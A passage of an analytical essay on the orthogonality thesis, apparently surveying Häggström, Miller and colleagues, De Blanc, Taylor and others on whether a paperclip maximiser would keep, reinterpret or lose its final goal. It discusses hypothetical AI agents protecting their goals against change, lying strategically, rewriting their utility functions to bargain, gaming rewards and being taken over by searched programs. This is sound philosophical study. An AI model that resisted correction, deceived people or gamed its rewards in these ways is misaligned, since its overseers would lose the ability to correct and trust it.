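Whether an agent would protect its goal depends on how it scores the future. A commenter in the same discussion distinguishes two possible rules:

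$$\sum_t V_0(s_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V_0$ is its value under the agent's present goal, and $V_t$ is its value under whatever goal the agent has at that time. Under the first rule, an agent that can make 10 clips a day for 100 days scores 1,000 if it keeps its goal and 10 if it drops the goal after a day. Under the second, its best plan is to adopt a very easy goal immediately, such as wanting the sun to rise. Ronya follows neither rule, because she doesn't count failures at a goal she will no longer have.

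Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser follows the first rule, because it counts clips over the lifetime of the universe. The timing problem is therefore a good objection to the claim that all rational agents would protect their goals, but not to the claim that this agent would.

### Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon

Müller and Cannon consider four reasons why an intelligent agent might keep pursuing a strange goal: it can't reflect on the goal, it can but never does, it reflects on the goal but never revises it, or it revises the goal but never acts on the new one. They think all four conflict with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

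In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Häggström rules out the first possibility because a superintelligence can, by definition, do any kind of thinking that humans can. He also rules out the last because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve, so an AI that went on making paperclips wouldn't have changed its goal.

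He leaves open how often such an agent would reflect on its final goal. It would certainly reflect on its subgoals, and it might find it useful to take a more detached view occasionally, as people do. But he expects it to revise its final goal rarely or never, except in special situations involving other agents. It could think about ecosystems at length and still conclude that making them its goal would lead to fewer paperclips.

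Häggström also points out that calling a thought "accessible" to a machine is ambiguous. It might mean that the machine can consider whether the thought is true, or that the machine would also conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence can make a thought less accessible in the second sense. For example, a clever agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely than a foolish one to believe it.

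The Go machine can similarly consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means winning fewer games, the claim is false, because the number of wins is among the things held equal. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine can accept the claim and keep acting as before, since its only goal is to win at Go.

This convincingly answers the objection that the line is arbitrary, because it doesn't require the machine to avoid any thoughts. But it doesn't settle whether some goals are better in themselves, or whether knowing this would change what the machine wants.

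Explanations differ as to why people change their goals. Häggström suggests that we lack a clear view of our final goals, if we have any, so we try out different ones until something feels right. Dung suggests in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as the need for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Hunger strikers, though, can at least override such a drive. Totschnig accepts that people's motives are often muddled, but he thinks people sometimes change their goals because they have changed their minds about where value comes from.

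These explanations are hard to test. If someone gives up politics to look after their family, we can say that their final goal changed, or that they always wanted to be useful and found a better way. Häggström faced a similar problem when the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more and switch goals. He answered that an AI that switched would have had a different goal all along, something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He later admitted that this is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal.

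### When a fixed-goal agent would change its goal

Under the finality argument, an agent could change its goal when the change serves the old one. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss three such situations that Omohundro identified: the agent might have a preference about its own utility function, need to save storage space, or want to influence other agents.

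An agent can sometimes delete part of its goal to save space without changing its behaviour. Suppose an agent wants paperclips if a certain mathematical conjecture is true and staples if it is false. Once it has proved the conjecture, it can delete the part about staples and behave exactly as before.

A threat can lead an agent to change its goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI kidnaps a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a mountain-sized heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The maximiser obeys because this leads to more paperclips.

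It would need to be confident that the threat and the promise were real. Suppose it expects to make $10^{20}$ clips if the kidnapper is bluffing and it keeps its goal, and none if it gives up its goal to a bluffer. If $p$ is the chance that the kidnapper is serious, it should obey only if

$$p \times 10^{17} > (1-p) \times 10^{20}$$

That requires $p$ to exceed about 99.9%. Häggström adds that the example works under both classical versions of decision theory but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach designed partly to protect agents from blackmail.

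Agents can also change their goals to make their promises believable. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which an AI promises to reward Alice if she helps it. Suppose her help is worth 1,000 clips to the AI and giving the reward would lose it 100. Once she has helped, the AI would do better to keep the reward. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the AI gets nothing. If the AI visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking the promise would be as bad as losing 200 clips, she can trust it, and it gains 900 clips overall.

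A change like this is worthwhile only if the AI cares how others treat it and they can see at least part of its utility function. A good reputation can sometimes serve the same purpose. So could a deposit with someone Alice trusts, which would let the AI keep its original goal.

Complete honesty can be a disadvantage, though. In another example, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and only raids the fields if it can't tell which it is. An AI that cannot lie would say so if its castle were strong, so its silence would reveal a weak one. If the AI loses 1,000 clips when its castle is destroyed and 200 in a raid, an honest AI loses 500 on average, while a known liar loses only 200. If 600 clips were lost in a raid, honesty would be better.

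Miller and colleagues give several other examples:

- Two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that visibly hates receiving less than $80 will probably get it, unless the other agent has made the same change.
- Someone makes an absurd threat to destroy $10^{20}$ paperclips. Even if the chance that the threat is real is only $10^{-12}$, the expected loss is 100 million clips. The agent might change its utility function so that it would never give in to such threats.
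- An agent expects to meet enemies who will want to harm it. It changes its goal so that it hates green paperclips, and its enemies make huge numbers of them. This serves the original goal, which was indifferent to colour.

Such changes can also go badly wrong. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each rewrites its goal to value both objects equally. A third AI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They might accept, because peace would allow enough extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip maximiser would have agreed to both changes and ended up hating paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first change on the condition that any later change must also be an improvement by its original goal, but its ally would then have had less reason to trust it.

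Miller and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to what they call a "strong" orthogonality thesis, that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. (Yudkowsky's strong version, described earlier, is a different claim.) They accept that nearly any such pairing is possible in some environment. For example, an agent far more powerful than everyone around it has little reason to bargain away its goal.

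### What moral knowledge would have to do

A threat or a bargain appeals to what the agent already wants, but a moral argument would have to persuade it to stop making paperclips for a reason unrelated to paperclips. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), some philosophers argue that practical rationality consists entirely of taking suitable means to one's ends. If they are right, the agent could ignore the moral argument without being irrational.

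Häggström says moral knowledge would change the goal of every sufficiently intelligent agent only if three things are true: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), such an agent can learn them (which he calls moral cognitivism), and knowing them makes it act on them (a strong form of moral internalism). He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out.

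Dung reports that in a 2020 survey, about 65% of philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. So at most 41% held both views. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the share smaller.

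Many internalists also hold a weaker view than Häggström's third condition. They think that someone who judges an act to be right will be motivated to do it if they are psychologically normal or practically rational, but that other motives may be stronger. A paperclip maximiser might not be normal in the relevant sense, or it might be slightly motivated to be kind and much more strongly motivated to make paperclips.

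Dung argues that even strong internalism doesn't rule out a brilliant and ruthless agent. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics but feel no motivation to behave well. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because the professor uses "ought" to mean "what other people call right". By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximiser could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and internalism would imply only that it wasn't sincere.

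This is a strong reply to anyone who treats internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks fully understanding suffering would cause any intelligent agent to care about it. Müller and Cannon attribute a similar view to Kant, who held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. This view is a claim about how minds work and needs its own evidence.

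Totschnig's argument doesn't depend on moral realism. He thinks an agent's understanding of the world affects whether its goal seems valid to it. It also affects what the goal means to the agent, but that is a separate problem. He argues that a general intelligence would understand that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it. It would therefore adopt whatever goal its own values supported, not just any goal its makers gave it. He claims that this holds whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will.

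His argument has two weaknesses. The first is that justifications have to end somewhere. If the goal of making paperclips needs a value to support it, that value may need another, and the agent will eventually reach something it cares about for no further reason. For a paperclip maximiser, that could be paperclips. This is especially likely if values come from the agent's own will, because its will is to make paperclips.

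The second weakness in Totschnig's argument is that the agent might agree that nothing supports its goal and still not care. To give up a goal because it is unsupported, an agent has to want its goals to have support. The argument is more convincing for an agent that already wants this, or for one whose makers gave it a goal that never became its own.

If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true and the agent does change its goal, it might still have a single final goal. Häggström mentions a possibility that Bostrom discusses, in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence would then have moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure. This would take at least as much science and engineering as making paperclips, so an agent that gave up paperclips for moral reasons could have just as much reason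 to industrialise a planet.

Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that the orthogonality thesis suggests an agent could settle on almost any goal, while the Tall Order suggests that every agent would end up with the same one. Agents might instead settle on one of a limited number of goals, depending on where they started, and making paperclips might or might not be one of those goals.

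### Whether refusing to revise the goal damages other skills

Dung argues that someone who wants to refute the orthogonality thesis has to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. It isn't enough to show that a clever agent would understand ethics, or that its abilities might lead it to change its goals.

He finds some evidence against such a link in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding what it does. Designers can train a system to pursue many different rewards, including pointless ones. Some AIs that play video games have become very good at collecting points by moving in circles indefinitely, because this earned more than playing as their designers intended.

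Dung leaves open whether the same would be true of an agent that can handle a wide range of complex tasks in the real world. He also notes that the reward must not be too rare. On an empty planet, an agent that learned only from rewards for finished steel paperclips would receive none until it had worked out how to make steel. It would need to start with general skills or find another way to measure its progress. But an agent whose goal was to cure a disease could have the same difficulty, and neither agent would learn the chemistry it needed just by being able to revise its goal.

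According to Dung, the philosopher Peter Railton suggests that goals and abilities might be linked, because learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to ethical considerations may depend on each other. Railton points to research on psychopaths, who have cognitive as well as moral deficits. If he is right, removing an AI's moral sensitivity might seriously impair its general problem-solving.

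This is a prediction about ability, but the evidence comes from humans, whose moral and intellectual abilities develop together. An AI might acquire them differently, and Railton doesn't claim that every superintelligence would have to be moral. His hypothesis is also about moral sensitivity, not the ability to revise a goal. An agent with a fixed goal of relieving suffering could respond to ethical considerations without ever revising that goal.

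Science and engineering clearly do require the ability to question subgoals. An agent trying to make its blast furnace hotter may discover that the ore is the real problem, and it would be a poor engineer if it could never give up the subgoal of a hotter furnace. A paperclip maximiser can give up such a subgoal, since only its final goal is fixed.

Protecting a goal has its clearest disadvantage when an agent redesigns itself. Suppose a new design would double a paperclip maximiser's output if its goal survived, but has a 60% chance of producing an agent that wants something else and makes no paperclips. The expected output is only $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$ times the current output, so the maximiser should refuse. An agent that didn't mind what its successor wanted could accept, and Goertzel expects such agents to have this advantage. The maximiser would have to find a safer design or learn to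 predict more reliably which changes would preserve its goal.

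## Whether a fixed goal survives new science and competition

A paperclip maximiser that turns down every risky redesign could still become unsure what its goal means. The goal refers to things the agent believes exist, such as wire, paper and solid objects, and its science may replace these. An agent's ontology is the set of things and categories it uses to describe the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it needs a new way to tell which states of the world meet its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

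### What counts as a paperclip

Petersen (2016) points out in *Superintelligence as superethical* that, even without new physics, "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle what counts as a paperclip. Staples might count, and so might clips that would snap as soon as anyone used them, or clips only 20 nanometres long. The metal in one ordinary three-centimetre clip would make about $3 \times 10^{18}$ clips of that last kind, so an agent that counted them would put its effort into microscopic manufacturing, while one that didn't would need far more steel.

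Petersen also asks whether objects that look exactly like paperclips count as paperclips if they could never hold paper, because the agent has turned all the paper, and everyone who might clip it, into more of them. If they don't count, the agent has to leave some paper and people alone, or at least build paper mills and machines that file documents. Either way, the agent needs a large industry. Totschnig takes up the example and argues that nobody can predict which answer a superintelligence would reach, because it depends on disputed philosophical questions such as what determines a word's meaning.

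Petersen suggests that an engineer might keep the goal's meaning fixed by specifying the alloy, shape and size of the objects without mentioning their purpose. Totschnig disagrees, because technical terms depend on theories too. Physicists define the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so the definition relies on their understanding of light, vacuums and time. If that understanding turned out to be confused, the agent would have to reinterpret its goal or give it up as meaningless. Totschnig compares this to receiving an old instruction about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

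Nothing in modern chemistry closely matches phlogiston, but the metre has survived several redefinitions. It has been the length of a metal bar and a multiple of a wavelength of light from krypton, and each change left the measured lengths of existing bridges practically the same. A new theory has to account for what people could already measure, so they can usually use it to define a unit very close to the old metre. They can usually define something very close to the old concept of steel wire too, as long as the new physics still predicts how the wire bends and breaks.

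New science is more troublesome when it raises questions the old definition never settled, such as whether clips in a simulated world count. Petersen thinks an agent could answer these by looking for the most coherent combination of beliefs and goals. He proposes coherence because, as in the finality argument, there is no higher goal to judge a final goal by. He suggests that coherence is substantial enough to guide the agent but too formal to be a goal itself. It may still leave several answers open, because a goal that includes simulated clips can be as coherent as one that excludes them.

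Petersen also describes a model, which Bostrom favours, in which the agent weights each possible utility function by how likely it is to be right. For paperclips, this would favour whichever interpretation allows the most clips. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that 20-nanometre clips count. The metal from one ordinary clip could still make an expected three trillion clips that count, so the agent would make tiny ones. It would know what to do, but nearly all its work would depend on an interpretation it thought was almost certainly wrong.

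### De Blanc's procedure for translating a goal

De Blanc proposes a way to carry a utility function from an old model of the world to a new one, when both models have a finite number of states. For each state, a model gives the probability of each observation and the probability that each action will lead to each of the other states.

The procedure looks for a translation, $\phi$, that matches each new state with an old one, or with a mixture of old ones. The utility of a new state $s$ is then the average utility of the old states $o$ that it matches:

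$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{o} \phi(o \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(o)$$

To find a good translation, a computer does the following:

1. It starts with a guess at $\phi$ and at a second translation that goes from the old states to the new ones.
2. It takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the prediction back.
3. It compares this with what the new model predicts directly, then runs the same test in the other direction.
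4. It checks that matching states lead to similar observations.
5. It adjusts both translations to make the total mismatch as small as it can. De Blanc measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs of the program was:

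| Position in the new model | Matching position in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

Only the old position 4 had any utility, so the agent now wants to stand at position 5, the right-hand end of the longer corridor. Most people would expect this result.

The answer is less obvious if the agent's goal was to stand at position 3. In the old model, that was both the third position from the left and the one next to the right-hand end, but in the new model these are different places. The translation gives position 4 a utility of 1 and position 3 a utility of about 0.5, so the agent would choose position 4, next to the right-hand end. Nothing in its original goal favoured that choice, which comes entirely from how the translation matches the two models.

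De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, whereas a paperclip maximiser would keep building new instruments and machines. He suggests that programmers could translate the goal into a family of possible ontologies before they switch the agent on. But that wouldn't help with a theory outside the family, and an agent that did its own physics for thousands of years would probably come up with one.

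The agent could avoid the crisis if its goal concerned only its sensor readings, as AIXI's does, because the set of possible readings doesn't depend on its theories. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the readings are only a proxy for what happens in the world. In Petersen's example, a maximiser that gets its reward when a camera shows a big pile of paperclips might learn to stare at photographs of paperclips, and it would then have much less reason to open a mine to make real ones.

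The problem can arise even with a clearly defined goal and unlimited computing power. The article *Ontology identification* describes an agent with both, and no similar rivals, whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond has a much clearer definition than happiness, but a hand-written utility function could still fail if the agent's idea of a carbon atom changed.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes as a general rule that, by default, learning what things are made of should not change what one values. A species that valued warmth could go on valuing it after discovering that heat is the motion of particles. Saying that agents should follow this rule doesn't show that they would. But an agent that wanted to preserve its goal would have a reason to follow it, because adopting a new interpretation that no longer counted the clips it had already made would look like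 a disaster by its current standards.

### The obliqueness thesis

Taylor finds the known ways of translating goals unsatisfying, and she takes this as one of several signs that goals and intelligence are not independent. She rejects both Yudkowsky's strong version of the orthogonality thesis and what she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She calls her own position the obliqueness thesis. In her view, some parts of an agent shift as it becomes more intelligent, but different agents can still end up with different values. Agents do not divide neatly into values that stay the same and beliefs that converge.

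She argues that a goal has to be stated in some ontology, and that more intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies. She says paperclips seem most relevant at around human-level intelligence and become a less natural category at higher levels.

In a 2026 discussion of this question, one commenter pointed out that physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after a course on quantum mechanics. Another replied that people's goals can change a great deal when they stop believing in God. Both can be right, because someone can't go on serving a God they no longer believe in, but quantum mechanics leaves art and sex much as they were. Paperclips are more like paintings, because a better theory of matter is unlikely to show that they never existed.

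Taylor first argues that an agent with little intelligence can't have fully consistent preferences in a complex world, because this would take too much computing. A highly intelligent agent tends to become consistent, partly because others can exploit it if it isn't. So its values change as its intelligence grows. This fits people well, since they start with inconsistent preferences and have to reconcile them. But an agent that ranks futures by the number of paperclips already has consistent preferences, though Taylor could fairly ask how an unintelligent system would come to have them.

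She also argues that beliefs and values are interchangeable to some extent. Suppose an agent thinks that ore is equally likely to lie to the north or the south. If it digs in the right place, it can make 100 clips from northern ore or 60 from southern ore, so digging north has an expected utility of 50 and digging south 30. A second agent thinks the ore is twice as likely to be in the north, but values clips half as much if the ore is there. Its expected utilities are about 33 and 20, which are in the same ratio, so it also digs north, and nobody could tell the two agents apart by watching what they do.

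Taylor infers that if beliefs aren't independent of intelligence, values probably aren't either, though she considers this argument weaker than the previous one. But both agents in the example could keep their utility functions forever, and if they updated their beliefs on the same evidence, they would go on making the same choices. So the argument shows that behaviour alone can't distinguish an agent's beliefs from its values, but it doesn't show that values have to change.

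Another of her arguments uses logical induction, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the algorithm's axioms, and its probabilities for these can settle at many different values. Before settling, the probabilities still shift as the algorithm makes them consistent with each other. If an agent used the same method to work out how good each outcome is, its values would shift too. This would apply to a paperclip maximiser that treated the value of an outcome as something still to be discovered, but much less to one that simply counted clips.

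Taylor also warns about programs that search through huge numbers of other programs. Such a search may find a program that has its own aims and takes over the system running the search. A paperclip maximiser might run searches like this to design better factories, so it would have to guard against takeovers, as would an agent with any other goal.

Taylor applies her view to Yudkowsky's story of the aliens who pay for paperclips. More intelligent people would come to different conclusions about what the aliens were likely to reward, and would eventually have to decide what counts as a paperclip. This is a good reason to doubt that the only difficulty a goal adds is working out how to achieve it, but it doesn't show that the extra difficulty is large. Taylor guesses that values are only about three degrees from the diagonal, but says it is unclear what question this guess answers.

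### Land's view and the argument from competition

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, written under the name lumpenspace, goes further than Taylor and argues that values shift in a particular direction. It follows the philosopher Nick Land, who holds that under selection, agents come to pursue self-preservation, resources and greater ability for their own sake, not just as means to other goals. On this view, intelligence is the highest end because it improves every other means. Neither author expects this shift to make agents kind to humans.

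According to the essay, a paperclip maximiser would have to keep translating between fundamental physics and the everyday idea of bent wire. It would also have to keep paperclips as its final goal after learning that the goal was an accident of its origins, and resist changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. All this takes computation, so the maximiser might lose to rivals that pursue power more directly. The essay does not estimate how much computation it would take.

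An earlier article, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, emphasises the effort of making the paperclips themselves, and argues that an AI that didn't make any would gradually displace those that did. It compares an AI's initial goal to a pencil balanced on its point. Skill can keep the pencil upright for a long time, but once it falls, it won't stand up again by itself.

Several commenters on lumpenspace's essay complained that it attacks a view nobody holds. They said that people who worry about AI already think it is difficult for an agent to keep its goal when its ontology changes, and that the strong orthogonality thesis is about which minds someone could design, not which ones competition favours. Even if they are right about the thesis, a maximiser with rivals would need to be efficient enough to survive.

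### How much a narrow goal would cost

A paperclip maximiser whose factories can double in number every year gets far more clips in the end by building factories first. During that time it would invest in the same things as a rival that wanted only to grow. If the competition never ended, the maximiser might never make any clips, but it would still have built mines, power stations and laboratories. This kind of competition is therefore a greater threat to paperclip production than to the growth of a civilisation.

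It can't put off guarding the goal in the same way. Suppose a rival puts everything into growth, while the maximiser spends a share $c$ of its resources on guarding its goal and grows more slowly in proportion. By the time the rival has doubled in size $n$ times, it is larger than the maximiser by a factor of

$$2^{cn}$$

An agent that grew from one kilogram of machinery to the mass of the Earth would double about 82 times. The rival's lead at that point depends heavily on $c$:

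| Share spent on guarding the goal | Size of the rival compared with the maximiser |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.06 times |
| 1% | 1.8 times |
| 10% | About 300 times |

An overhead of 10% would be ruinous in a long race, but 0.1% would hardly matter. Interpreting the goal seems likely to fall near the low end. If a million of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers worked full-time on deciding what counts as a paperclip, they would be about 0.03% of the workforce, and the rival would end up less than 2% larger.

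The rival also has to do most of the translation. Anyone who runs a railway has to connect physics with everyday things such as wheels, bridges and timetables. "Paperclip" adds one more everyday category to the millions that an industrial economy already uses. The people or machines that run a furnace can judge their work by the quality of the steel, without thinking about paperclips.

An agent that valued intelligence for its own sake would have a similar and perhaps worse problem. It would have to define intelligence, which people find harder than defining a paperclip. It would also have to check that its new designs were becoming more intelligent and not just better at passing its tests. Only an agent that didn't care what it turned into could avoid this work entirely.

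The maximiser could lose much more by having to reject redesigns to protect its goal. The essay's argument is stronger here, but the size of the loss depends on how well the agent can check a design, which nobody knows.

The maximiser could also copy any successful strategy from its rivals, except giving up its final goal. If an agent that loved knowledge discovered a better alloy, the maximiser could use the alloy, study how its rival had organised the research and set up a similar laboratory. It would always be somewhat behind in anything it had to copy, and a fast enough rival might win before it could catch up.

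Competition may not favour intelligence. One commenter argued that selection tends to remove any intelligence whose benefits don't justify the energy it uses. If technology reaches its limits, the winners might be "locusts", fairly simple machines that spread through space and consume whatever energy they find. The essay's author answered a similar point about ants by saying that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. Another commenter thought that the winning groups would combine simple machines with very intelligent strategists. If so, selection favours having enough intelligence for the task, which an agent that treats intelligence as a means can also have.

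### Whether one goal gives enough guidance

Heylighen expects a single goal to be a handicap for a different reason. Evolution has given animals many separate mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. These mechanisms often conflict, and Heylighen thinks this makes animals more robust. Someone walking towards food may hear a twig crack, and fear then overrides hunger without any calculation of total utility.

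He uses chess to illustrate his point that an agent without such guides would be overwhelmed by possibilities. A player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces around $4 \times 10^{88}$ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A paperclip maximiser would have to protect its factories from hurricanes, rust, termites and countless other threats. Solutions also create new problems. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps out termites but makes rust more likely.

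Chess is a strange example here, because programs whose only aim is to win play it far better than people do. Instead of examining every sequence of moves, they use rough signs of a good position, such as having more pieces or a safer king, and look further ahead only where it seems worthwhile. A maximiser could likewise have thousands of alarms and rules of thumb, some of them in conflict, and keep those that tended to lead to more paperclips. It could even have something that worked like fear. Heylighen makes a good case that an intelligent agent needs many local standards, but they don't all have to be final goals.

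The maximiser's rules of thumb might become final goals. A part of it whose job was to prevent rust could come to resist any change that increased rust, even one that would lead to more paperclips. The maximiser would have to keep checking its rules of thumb against its original goal, which would add to the resources it needs to protect that goal.

### A maximiser without rivals

If a maximiser became a singleton, it would have no rival to exploit its inefficiency. If it were 10% less efficient than another agent, it could still build almost everything that agent could, only more slowly. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* replies that staying in control would still be hard, since a singleton has to repair itself, watch for new threats and keep its descendants obedient.

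In the discussion, the author proposes the word "Lonelyton" for a single power that effectively controls its domain but isn't perfectly stable, such as Rome, the Aztec Empire or the British Empire. Britain was very inventive at its height, then stagnated and lost its empire, while its former parts carried on the competition. The author expects a power that controlled much of space to face the same choice between becoming more intelligent and falling apart.

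All of these empires had neighbours or rivals, and their rulers died and left power to people with other aims. A machine that could copy its goal exactly might avoid this problem of succession. The history of empires is better evidence that the parts of a large organisation diverge than that its central goal must change. The need to stay intelligent also doesn't show that a singleton must value intelligence for its own sake, since intelligence would help it make paperclips.

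Another commenter, who had read a draft, argued that whether a singleton could keep its goal depends on the goal. Some goals contain contradictions that the agent would discover only later, so they could not last. A narrow goal might avoid this, leaving time, money and power as the main obstacles. If this is right, a simple goal such as making paperclips is more likely to last than a richer one such as making the world beautiful, because it contains less that could prove contradictory.

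### What human evolution shows

Natural selection favours whatever leads to more surviving descendants, but it has produced people who use birth control, join monasteries and devote their lives to mathematics. The essay takes this as evidence that goals broaden as intelligence grows. Someone looking at the Large Hadron Collider would not guess that its builders descended from animals selected for finding food and mates. Similarly, an urge to explore the next valley grew into a project to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

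The comparison with a fixed-goal agent is flawed because evolution has no goals, and people did not start out with reproduction as their final goal and then reason their way out of it. They had desires for food, sex, status and company, which tended to lead to children in the conditions where those desires evolved. So human history is good evidence that selecting for a result doesn't reliably produce a mind that wants that result, but much weaker evidence about whether a mind that did want it would stop wanting it.

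Evolution also has little control over what each person learns to want. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes how the animals of one generation go through billions of steps of learning, but almost everything they learn is lost when they die. Differences in reproduction then slightly change the mix of inherited traits. Pope concludes that human evolution is a bad analogy for how training gives AI systems their abilities. It may be an equally bad analogy for an agent that can inspect its own goal and copy it into a new machine.

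Physicists at the collider still enjoy sugar, fall in love and compete for status, so great intelligence can coexist with motives much older than science. The essay accepts this but argues that such motives take on new forms. A taste for exploration might lead to a telescope because nobody specified what was to be explored. The goal of increasing the number of paperclips leaves much less room for reinterpretation.

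Natural selection may still be changing human aims. Suppose 1% of people strongly want large families, always pass this desire on to their children and have 10% more surviving children than everyone else. They would make up half the population after about 48 generations, or roughly 1,200 years. Real inheritance is much less reliable, so the change would be slower, if it happened at all. But the example shows that competition can favour a narrow aim over a broad love of knowledge, contrary to Land's argument.

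## Whether aiming directly at a goal blocks discovery

A paperclip maximiser that kept its goal and had no rivals could still develop very little technology if aiming at paperclips steered it away from the discoveries it needed. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that ambitious goals often have this effect, because the steps that lead to such a goal may look nothing like it.

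One of their examples is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, they have to push their fingers further in, which seems to make things worse. Someone who judged every move by how far it brought their fingers out would never get free. A maximiser on an empty planet could make a similar mistake. Electric motors would eventually let it make far more clips, but the first experiments with magnets make none, so an agent that judged each project by its immediate output would drop the experiments.

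The agent could reward itself for intermediate steps, but only if it knew what they were. Lehman and Stanley think that identifying these steps is difficult or impossible for very ambitious goals. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* gives the general rule that the more ambitious the objective, the less a searcher learns from measuring progress towards it. Stanley applies the idea well beyond computer programs. A summary of his interview on the podcast Brain Inspired suggests that an open-ended path might be the key to artificial general intelligence.

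### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's alternative is an algorithm called novelty search, which looks for behaviour that differs from anything it has found so far. In their experiments it evolves small neural networks that control simulated robots. It works as follows:

1. The program tries out each robot in a population and records its behaviour, such as where it ends up.
2. It scores each robot by how different its behaviour is from that of other robots, including those in an archive of earlier discoveries.
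3. It adds a robot's behaviour to the archive if the score is above a threshold.
4. It makes slightly altered copies of the highest-scoring robots and starts again.

The novelty score of a behaviour $x$ is its average distance from its $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

If $k$ is 3 and the nearest neighbours are at distances of 2, 3 and 4, the score is 3. If they are at distances of 20, 30 and 40, it is 30.

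This differs from trying things at random, because the archive makes the program less likely to repeat earlier behaviours. The networks also start small and grow, so the program tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones. A two-legged robot might begin by falling over in various ways. Once it has tried those, it can do something new only by staying upright for a while, and eventually by walking.

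Lehman and Stanley tested this in mazes. Their robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the exit. Novelty search rewarded it for finishing somewhere new, while the ordinary method, fitness-based search, rewarded it for finishing close to the exit. A third method chose which robots to copy at random. The table shows how many runs of each method produced a robot that reached the exit.

| Maze | Runs per method | Novelty search | Fitness-based search | Random selection |
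|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | Not tested |

Novelty search took an average of about 18,000 trials to solve the medium maze, and fitness-based search took about 56,000. The hard maze has dead ends close to the exit, and the correct route first leads away from the exit. In that maze, fitness-based search kept copying robots that had finished in the dead ends, and it did no better than random selection.

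### When novelty is too easy to find

The third maze shows a serious weakness. Two of its walls were missing, so a robot could leave and wander through empty space, where it could always finish somewhere new without learning anything about the route to the exit.

Novelty search can avoid this failure even when the space of possible behaviours is large. In the closed hard maze, Lehman and Stanley also recorded 200 points along each robot's path, so that 400 numbers described its behaviour instead of two. Novelty search still found the exit without significant loss of performance. The walls and the gradual growth of the networks probably kept it from spending all its time on useless variations. But its success rate was lower in more difficult closed mazes. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it solved a "very hard" maze in 39 of 50 runs and an "extremely hard" one in 24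 of 50.

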